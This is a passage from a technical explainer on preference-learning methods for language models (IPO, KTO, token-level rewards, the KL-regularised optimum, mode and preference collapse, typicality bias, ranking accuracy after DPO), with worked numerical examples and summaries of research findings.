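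For the two bread replies with β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats. Every pair starts with the same IPO loss of 25, since ρ is zero for all responses. After the training described above, B leads A by 3 nats in log-ratio, and the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. If B's lead grew beyond 5 nats, the loss would rise, and training would shrink the lead back toward 5. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss to show that the optimal policy's log-probability gap is the reference model's gap plus the target. For B and A, that would be −33 + 5 = −28.

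Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on choices among three abstract options. In a dataset where one option won all its comparisons, DPO moved towards giving that option 100% probability at every setting of β, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. These tests did not use language models, and a real DPO run usually stops long before that point.

For each preference pair, the DPO and IPO losses depend only on β and the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Losses of this kind apply the same regularisation to prompts where the reference model is poor and prompts where it is already ideal. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such a loss cannot improve the policy on the first group without also moving it away from the ideal on the second.

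**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) trains on single responses labeled, for example, thumbs up or thumbs down. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Because there is no paired response to compare against, KTO compares each response's log-ratio with a baseline z₀, the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses (the KL divergence). If the policy makes all its usual output more probable along with a desirable response, the baseline also rises and the loss does not improve.

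In principle, the baseline also removes the partition function. At the optimum, each log-ratio is r/β − log Z(x), and subtracting the average for the same prompt cancels log Z(x). In practice, KTO uses one rough estimate of z₀ for a whole batch, so the cancellation is only approximate. It computes this estimate by pairing each prompt with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero.

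If z₀ is 1 nat and β is 0.1, the specific reply B, labelled desirable, has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1) = 0.475. The stock reply A, labelled undesirable, has a loss of 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.450. Both started at 0.5. (The full loss has separate multipliers for desirable and undesirable responses, which are 1 by default.)

DPO gives a difficult pair, one with a very negative margin, a weight close to one. In KTO, an example instead has the most influence when its log-ratio is near the baseline, and less as the log-ratio moves away in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this protects the model from wrong labels, since a desirable response with a very low log-ratio may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

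The researchers compared KTO with DPO by splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable response. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, was 40.0% after DPO, 53.5% after KTO and 49.5% after KTO without the baseline. KTO also tolerates unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses. *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models and cites this tolerance as an advantage.

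### Reading the reward token by token

Like the log-ratio, the implicit reward of a response is a sum with one term per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what each term means. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice, whereas reinforcement learning for language models usually treats each token as a separate choice, applying the KL penalty at every token and adding the reward model's score only at the last one.

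Their derivation uses the value V(s) of an unfinished text s, which is the reward that an optimal policy can still expect from that point on, after subtracting future KL penalties. If a is the next token and s′ is the text after adding it, then under the optimal policy

β × log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The left-hand side is the implicit reward of one token. The right-hand side is the token's immediate reward plus the change in what the policy can expect afterwards. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage. (The Q in the paper's title is the value of a text together with a particular next token.)

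Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the reward depends only on whether the finished answer is right. After "The capital is", the value might be 0.8. If the next token is "Sydney", it might drop to 0.1, which gives that token an implicit reward of −0.7. The rest of the sentence makes little difference to the outcome, so its tokens have implicit rewards near zero.

Adding the terms for a whole response cancels the intermediate values, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value, β × log Z(x), cancels within a pair as before, so the token-by-token derivation leads to the same DPO loss.

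Labels for whole responses cannot determine a unique reward for each token, because different assignments can add up to the same total. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that the log-ratio form can represent any per-token reward, up to differences that affect neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. How accurately a trained model credits individual tokens depends on its training data. Some later methods rely on interpreting the log-ratio as a per-token reward. For example, *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses a DPO-trained model to estimate token rewards, assuming that a response's reward is a linear combination of its tokens' rewards. Wang and colleagues describe methods that build the token-level view into training itself.

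The direct evidence is limited but encouraging. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about whether to negotiate a job offer of 38,000, then changed the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. The implicit rewards changed at the tokens with the errors and hardly anywhere else, although the training labels compared only whole summaries. This was an illustrative example, and the researchers call for larger studies.

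In theory, the most probable response under an optimal policy has the highest sum of reward and β times its log-probability under the reference model. They therefore also tested whether searching for more probable text would find better summaries. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable unfinished texts at each step. Keeping five improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers attribute to over-optimisation of an imperfect reward.

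## What would perfect training change, and what would it leave as it was?

If training reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the policy's probability for each response would be the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), as derived above. Real training falls short of this optimum, but it is the target of both RLHF and DPO, so any fault in it would remain even with unlimited data and compute.

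In an invented example, a user asks for the name of a moon of Saturn, and the reference model has three possible answers. Europa and Io are moons of Jupiter, so each gets a reward of 0. Titan is correct and gets a reward of 1.

| | Europa | Io | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 0.512 | 0.256 | 0.232 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.183 | 0.451 |

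Titan gains probability in both cases, but with β = 1 it is still the least likely answer, and the user gets a wrong answer 77% of the time. The implicit reward does not reflect this. Titan's log-ratio is 1 nat higher than Europa's when β is 1 and 2 nats higher when β is 0.5. Multiplying by β gives a difference of exactly 1 in both cases, so both policies score the answers perfectly.

In general, a response becomes more probable if its reward is above β × log Z(x) and less probable if its reward is below it. In the example, this cut-off is 0.16 when β is 1 and 0.25 when β is 0.5. The cut-off is higher for prompts that the reference model already tends to answer very well, so a decent response to such a prompt can lose probability.

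### Equally good responses keep their ratio

Europa is twice as probable as Io in every row of the table. The two have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the relation between any two responses to a prompt as

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β.

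If two responses have equal rewards, the last term is zero and β does not affect the ratio, whether the responses are good or bad. For example, if the reference model had also answered "Enceladus", another moon of Saturn, a tenth as often as "Titan", and both answers had the same reward, the perfectly trained model would still answer "Enceladus" a tenth as often.

Among responses with the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities. If labellers do not care whether an answer uses British or American spelling, equally good answers will keep the reference model's mix of the two. The overall mix can still change if spelling is correlated with something labellers do care about.

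### No response reaches zero, and none leaves it

Multiplying the reference model's probability for a response by exp(r/β) leaves it at zero if it was zero and above zero otherwise, because exp(r/β) is positive for any finite reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a short proof that nonzero probabilities stay above zero, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model gives one or a few outputs nearly every time.

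That conclusion holds only if "collapse" means a probability of exactly zero. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally probable under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a common setting in reinforcement learning, the higher-reward response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, whose probability is still above zero but too small for any user ever to see it.

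A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the range of the rewards sets a more useful limit on what training can change. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, perfect training cannot raise or lower any probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A response that the reference model gives once in a trillion times can become no more frequent than about once in 45 million. The same limit applies to the total probability of a group of responses, such as all correct proofs of a theorem. To make a policy do something that its reference practically never does, a developer needs a small β, a wide range of rewards or a different reference.

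When the penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the optimal policy can't include responses that the reference model never gives. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that it can include them if the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead, provided they have higher rewards than all the responses the reference model does give.

### When a rare response overtakes a common one

Response y₂, which is rarer than y₁ under the reference model, becomes the more probable of the two only if

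r₂ − r₁ > β × (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

Europa starts out six times as probable as Titan, a gap of 1.79 nats. To become more probable than Europa, Titan needs a reward advantage of more than 0.90 when β is 0.5 and more than 1.79 when β is 1. Its advantage is 1, which is enough only in the first case. The two answers would be equally probable at β ≈ 0.56.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. Two of them had high rewards, 0.75 and 1, and the better one was rarer by 1.90 nats. The rule predicts that the preference will switch at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the common output at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10.

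Whole responses usually differ in log-probability by far more than 2 nats. The specific reply about the dense loaf was 33 nats less probable than the stock reply under the reference model. With β = 0.1, it would need a reward advantage of 3.3 to overtake the stock reply, meaning labellers would have to prefer it 96% of the time. With a more ordinary advantage of 1.6, β would have to be below 0.05. An optimal policy, whose implicit reward is exactly right, can therefore still assign a higher probability to the rejected response in a pair than to the chosen one.

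But the gap is for only one exact wording of the advice. If all its wordings have the same reward, the rule applies to their total probability, which may be only slightly lower than that of the stock reply, or even higher.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard the reference model's influence on the optimum as a bias. Their standard, preference matching, is that if 70% of people prefer one response to another, the policy should give it 70% of the time when choosing between the two. A policy meets this standard if its probabilities are proportional to exp(r), with no reference model in the formula.

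With β = 1, the optimal policy's odds between two responses are the human preference odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. For a prompt that asks for a drink suggestion, 70% of people might prefer "tea" to "coffee" while the reference model outputs "coffee" nine times as often as "tea". The policy's odds for tea are then 7/3 × 1/9 ≈ 0.26, so it outputs "tea" 21% of the time. If the reference model outputs "coffee" 99 times as often, "tea" drops to 2%. Xiao and colleagues call such extreme cases preference collapse.

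The calculation assumes a perfect reward, so a better reward model would not help. Replacing the KL divergence with another member of the same mathematical family would not help either. A lower β gives people's preferences more weight relative to the reference model, but also exaggerates them. In the first tea example, β ≈ 0.28 happens to give exactly 70%. Any lower value makes tea too frequent, and other prompts would need other values.

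Xiao and colleagues measured how unbalanced real reference models are by sampling two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and comparing their probabilities. One response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas a reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. This is only weak evidence that Llama-2-7B neglects minority views, because the imbalance may come from differences in length, as the researchers suggest. Two long replies that both recommend tea can easily differ by 20 nats in log-probability, which would count as extreme imbalance even though their advice is the same.

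The proposed remedy drops the reference model from the objective and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y|x). The average of this bonus is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The optimum is exactly the preference-matching policy, which for the moon question gives Europa and Io 21% each and Titan 58%.

The plain version failed on real text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each next token and usually indicates natural text. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a perplexity of about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,343 after the new training, and its output no longer read like human writing. The damage to Llama-2-7B was much milder, with a perplexity of 5.48 after standard RLHF and 7.15 after the new training. Removing the reference model is equivalent to using one that gives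 every string of tokens the same probability, and nearly all such strings are nonsense.

A second version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest. The reference model returns as a test of what counts as natural language. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3:

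| | Standard RLHF | With the conditional entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The policy's preferences came closer to those of the reward model, but its responses more than doubled in length, and its entropy fell although the bonus was meant to raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on the responses above it. The last row shows that the standard policy had hardly moved from its reference, so most of its mismatch with the reward model came from the reference model.

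Matching is not always a sensible goal. For the moon question, it would leave 42% of answers wrong, and Xiao and colleagues require it only for prompts with no single correct answer. It is better suited to a model that simulates survey respondents than to an assistant asked for one good suggestion.

### Mode collapse by design

Chat models often show little variety even when a user asks for it. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 says Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked to pick a random weekday. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the training objective often has an optimum with little diversity, in the sense that some high-reward responses have a low probability. Many researchers instead treat the loss of diversity as a side effect of imperfect training.

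They describe two ways this happens. When β is small, slight differences in reward become enormous differences in probability, as in the 10⁴³ example. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's probability ratios. Equal rewards are standard in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. If one correct solution is 15 times as probable as another under the reference model, it is also 15 times as probable under the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. The reversed KL penalty, which many researchers had expected to protect diversity, also preserves this ratio.

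The researchers then asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded any correctly formatted answer. Across several values of β and several random seeds, the model ended up giving the same answer almost every time in all but one run. In most of these runs that answer was 1, which had been more likely than 2 before training.

This experiment shows more collapse than the theory predicts. Both answers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy would keep the model's starting ratio between them. A run that settles on 2 even reverses the original preference, which the formula rules out. This probably happens because the objective has nearly the same value for different mixtures of 1 and 2 when β is small, so chance differences between sampled batches can push the policy toward one answer. If so, the collapse occurs because training fails to reach the optimum.

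GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward for responses above a chosen quality threshold. The response in this group with the highest probability under the reference model serves as the batch's anchor. Each response in the group receives the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β times the anchor's reference log-probability minus its own. For a response 15 times less probable than the anchor under the reference model, the bonus is 2.71 × β. At the optimum, the bonus cancels the reference model's differences in probability among good responses and makes them all equally probable. With this reward, many of the runs on the 1-or-2 task produced both answers about equally often.

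On open-ended prompts, the difference was smaller. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave in ten attempts at a prompt. The starting model averaged 4.01, two standard reinforcement learning methods averaged 3.96 and 3.88, and the new reward averaged 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The differences between the starting model and the two standard methods are well within the margins of error, and the standard methods increased the variety of word sequences. In theory, making all good texts equally probable also has a drawback, because an idea that can be phrased in many ways would gain probability at the expense of one with few phrasings.

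Variety suffers even more without the KL penalty, so the penalty should not be blamed for collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing that goal and needing careful tuning. To fix this, the paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. The penalty keeps some of the reference model's variety in the policy, but cannot add variety that the reference model lacks.

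### Typicality bias

So far, the reward has not depended on how common a response is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in practice it does. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily processed text as more truthful. If labellers share this tendency, they will favour the more conventional of two equally good responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias and model the reward as

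r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α × log π_ref(y|x),

where r_true is the response's actual usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (Their formula also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Any positive α makes the exponent greater than one, which exaggerates the reference model's preferences. With α = β, the exponent is 2, and a 2:1 ratio between equally useful responses becomes 4:1.

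For the moon question with α = β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives Europa 69%, Io 17% and Titan 14%, compared with 45% for Titan without the bias. For Titan to become more likely than Europa, its true reward advantage would have to exceed (α + β) × 1.79 = 1.79, twice the previous threshold. DPO doesn't prevent this, because the labels bring back the text frequency that its score subtracts, and the loss counts that frequency as quality.

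Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for the correctness and overall helpfulness of each response. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, computed each response's probability under two base models, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. The more typical response's odds of having the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42% to 47% for each standard deviation increase in the difference between the two responses' typicality. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

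These values cannot go straight into the formula because the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per unit of average log-probability equals 0.0057 per nat of total log-probability. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.057, and a 2:1 ratio becomes 2.08:1. Using 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7 and a ratio of about 104:1. The smaller exponent still affects large differences, widening a gap of 33 nats by almost 2 nats.

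It is also uncertain how much of the effect is bias. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and clear text may well be more probable under a base model, so part of the estimated α could reflect real quality. The same problem affects a broader check by Zhang, Yu and colleagues on four preference datasets and five base models. They found that the preferred response was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, but they did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

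In theory, an entropy bonus could offset typicality bias. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding a bonus with weight η to the usual objective changes the exponent of π_ref from 1 to β/(β + η), which flattens the reference distribution. With a typicality bias of strength α, the exponent becomes (α + β)/(β + η), which returns to 1 when η equals α. But a developer would need a good estimate of α, and a much too large bonus leads toward the nonsense that Xiao and colleagues observed.

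*Verbalized Sampling* presents a prompting method that needs no training. The user asks for, say, five responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When models were asked directly to name a US state, they kept answering California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list probabilities, they were close to the frequencies of the state names in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Much of the original variety evidently survives in the trained model, even if ordinary sampling seldom shows it.

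### Is the optimum really less diverse?

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts asking for a uniformly random choice, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and the log-probabilities of options differed by over 14 nats in some cases. Perfect training alone is unlikely to explain such a gap. With β = 0.1, a gap of 14 nats between options that started out equal would require a reward difference of 1.4, meaning that labellers preferred one random pick to another 80% of the time. More plausibly, the gap was already present in the reference model or arose because training did not reach the optimum.

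Researchers disagree on which training stage causes the loss of diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set produced answers with only a single meaning. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, review further studies with mixed results. In some model families, the largest drop came during supervised fine-tuning, and in others during DPO. In one study, RLHF narrowed the range of a model's summaries but made no meaningful difference to its responses to instructions. If supervised fine-tuning causes the loss, the reference model is already less diverse, and even perfect preference training would not restore diversity among equally good responses.

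Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical, or by their average similarity when exact matches are too rare. They divide the gap in diversity between a trained policy and human responses into two parts, the gap between the policy and the optimum and the gap between the optimum and the human responses. More data can shrink the first part under suitable conditions, but the second can remain. They leave open whether the optimum is less diverse than human responses, which depends on the reward, the reference model and the human responses used for comparison.

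The moon question illustrates why no general answer is possible:

| Policy | Chance that two answers are identical |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 46% |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 38% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 37% |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 and typicality bias (α = 0.5) | 52% |

With a moderate β, perfect training makes the answers more varied, because it moves probability from a common answer to a rare one. With β = 0.1, almost every answer is Titan, which is what a user with a factual question would want. So little variety would be a fault if the user had asked for a story.

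Existing models can also be more or less varied than people, depending on the model and the task. Skobelev and colleagues compared the answers of four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large opinion surveys. For three of the models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people in the same demographic group. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. After supervised fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human survey answers, every model's typical match rate was within 10% of the human level. The experiments did not include preference training, so they do not show how much of preference training's effect on diversity comes from its optimum and how much comes from failing to reach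 that optimum.

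## Why do trained models still find many rejected responses more likely than the chosen ones?

After preference training, a language model often still gives the rejected response in a pair a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Angelica Chen, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the preference-trained open models tested gave the chosen response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets.

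They call this percentage the ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy instead counts the pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The two can disagree, as in the example of the dense loaf. Training put the specific reply B 3 nats ahead of the stock reply A by log-ratio, but A's log-probability was still 30 nats higher. If the labeller chose B, the pair is correct for reward accuracy and wrong for ranking accuracy. Before the first update, the implicit rewards are tied in every pair, but the policy already has the ranking accuracy of the reference model.

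### Measurements on open models

Chen and colleagues tested ten models without preference training and four with it on six datasets, using samples of 1,000 examples. For two of the DPO models, they also tested the supervised fine-tuned version from which DPO started. These are percentages of pairs ranked correctly by raw probability:

| Model | HH-RLHF (chatbot dialogues) | Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit posts) | Alpaca Farm (instructions) |
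|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.0 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2 | 23.5 | 41.5 |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5 | 23.4 | 42.1 |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7 | 23.4 | 41.9 |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1 | 23.4 | 42.1 |

DPO changed none of these figures by more than 0.6 points. GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored about the same as the others, which suggests that ranking accuracy mostly reflects features of the text that affect all language models similarly.

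Length is the most obvious reason. Chosen responses are usually longer, and the extra tokens lower their probability, which can push ranking accuracy below 50%. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) therefore ranks responses by average log-probability per token. On Alpaca Farm, this raises Zephyr's accuracy after DPO to 54.3%, but the model already scored 54.5% before DPO. Length can explain why the raw figures are below chance, but not why training hardly changes them. Chen and colleagues warn that the normalised figure may mean little in practice, because nobody knows how to sample text from length-normalised probabilities.

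### What perfect training would achieve

The researchers compared these results with an idealised ranking accuracy, which a policy would reach if it optimised the RLHF or DPO objective perfectly. If a share α of people prefer the chosen response, the optimal policy satisfies

log(π\*(chosen)/π\*(rejected)) = log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)) + (1/β) × log(α/(1 − α)).

This is the rule from the previous section, with the reward difference calculated from people's votes. Most datasets record only one vote or the majority's choice, so the researchers used Alpaca Farm, which has four votes per pair. They did not know every model's β, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10.

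| Model | Observed | Idealised: lowest | Idealised: median | Idealised: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

The lowest and median figures look too high. Idealised accuracy can only fall as β rises, so the lowest figure belongs to β = 10 and the median to β = 1. The researchers treated a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at β = 10 shifts the log-probability gap between two responses by only 0.69 nats. Whole responses usually differ by much more, so perfect training should leave Zephyr's accuracy near its reference model's 41.5% rather than raise it to 90%. At β = 1, a three-to-one vote shifts the gap by 1.1 nats, which is also too little to reverse most rankings.

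The comparison is more convincing at the small values of β that developers often use. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.01 as the official setting for Zephyr. At that value, a three-to-one vote corresponds to a shift of 110 nats towards the preferred response, enough to reverse nearly any ranking. Zephyr's 42% is therefore far below its optimum, although four votes give only a rough estimate of people's general preferences.

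### Few rankings change during training

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each. In one Pythia run, they followed 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly.

The loss fell and the margin grew throughout training, except on the pairs that went from a correct ranking to a wrong one. Yet when the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting. Poor generalisation cannot explain why so few rankings were corrected, because the model was training on these pairs.

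Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses did not raise ranking accuracy much either. It gives the model no information about how the chosen responses compare with the rejected ones.

### How far the loss must fall

The loss can improve while the ranking stays wrong, as a short proof shows. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. Let m be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one.

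1. The difference between the two log-ratios is m + c, so the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(β(m + c)).
2. This loss always falls as m rises.
3. The policy ranks the pair correctly when m is zero or more (the researchers count a tie as correct). At m = 0, the loss is −log σ(βc).
4. The ranking is therefore correct if and only if the loss is at or below −log σ(βc).

For the bread replies, c is 33 nats if the labeller chose B. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to −log σ(3.3) = 0.036 before B becomes as likely as A. At a loss of 0.1, which looks like a well-learned pair, B's log-probability would still be 10.5 nats below A's. As the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.036, the pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks from 0.5 to 0.036.

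The threshold depends strongly on β, although B has to gain the same 33 nats in every case:

| β | Loss at which B catches up with A |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.542 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000007 |

If the labeller had chosen A instead, c would be −33. With β = 0.1, the loss could then rise from 0.693 to 3.34 before the policy ranked the pair wrongly. A ranking that starts out correct is therefore as hard to reverse as one that starts out wrong. This matches Chen and colleagues' finding that most of the pairs ranked correctly at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly.

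Because c depends only on the reference model, a developer can find the hard pairs before training. In HH-RLHF, the hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones and tended to have more ambiguous labels.

With IPO, a policy can reach zero loss and still rank the responses wrongly. On the bread pair, for example, a policy with zero loss ranks B above A only if β is below about 0.015.

### The reference term as a margin

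Kyunghyun Cho, one of the co-authors, gives another way to read the loss. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is zero once a condition holds. For DPO, the condition is

log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) ≥ log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected).

The right-hand side is a margin in the older sense from ranking methods, meaning the lead the chosen response must have over the rejected one. Ranking methods often require the same lead for every pair, but here the reference model sets the lead separately for each pair. If the labeller chose A, A must stay at least 33 nats ahead of B. If the labeller chose B, the required lead is −33, so B may remain up to 33 nats behind A.

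Cho also objects that this margin depends on how confident the reference model is. Two reference models can rank all responses in the same order while one has log-probability gaps twice as large, in which case B could be 66 nats behind. He therefore multiplies the reference term by a separate coefficient. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the coefficient is γ and the loss is

−log σ(β(m + γc)).

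Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model from the loss. For the bread replies with β = 0.1, γ changes which pairs have the most weight at the start of training:

| γ | Starting weight if the labeller chose B | Starting weight if the labeller chose A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.964 |

With a large γ, training concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly and widens the gap between their chosen and rejected responses. Cho calls this a weird way to keep a policy close to its reference. He says ordinary DPO has much the same asymmetry, and that a policy that starts as a copy of its reference has almost nothing to learn. This is true of his hinge loss, which starts at zero, but DPO's logistic loss starts by weighting all pairs equally, so it also trains on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.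 Cho suspects that DPO's success comes less from its theory than from luck, randomness and careful tuning, including early stopping.

### Changing the strength of the reference

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of γ from 0 to 2 and kept the best model for each value. They measured ranking accuracy and win rate, the percentage of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. GPT-4 judged 500 responses to training prompts.

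A lower γ makes wrong rankings easier to correct. For the bread pair with B chosen, halving γ raises the loss at which the ranking flips, from 0.036 to 0.176. But higher ranking accuracy did not reliably produce better responses. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when γ was 1.25 or more, but not across the lower values. Among models whose weights had moved far from their starting point, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate.

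An ordinary DPO run showed a similar pattern over time. Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising modestly while win rate fell, even though the loss was still improving on both training and test data. The researchers suspect that widening the margin too far damages writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Their training experiments used only one preference dataset, and the win rates come from a single small model, so win rate may start to fall at a different point in other models.

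### Is low ranking accuracy a defect?

Chen and colleagues regard their result as evidence of fundamental flaws in RLHF and DPO. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from the ratio between the policy and its reference. However, they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality, since a model could rank pairs well and still write badly.

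The argument is strongest for short factual answers. In the question about Saturn's moons, the optimal policy with β = 1 gave Titan a higher log-ratio than Europa but still answered "Europa" more than twice as often. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that a response to a creative request only has to be better than another, whereas a solution to a reasoning problem is right or wrong, and training should make the right one likely.

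Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO has the same objective as RLHF only if the optimal policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. But DPO's derivation requires only that the chosen response have the higher log-ratio, which follows from its higher reward. When the condition fails, RLHF's optimal policy also gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and given accurate preference data, that same policy minimises DPO's loss. They have a stronger case that training can stall before the ranking becomes correct, because the gradient weakens as the policy improves on its reference.

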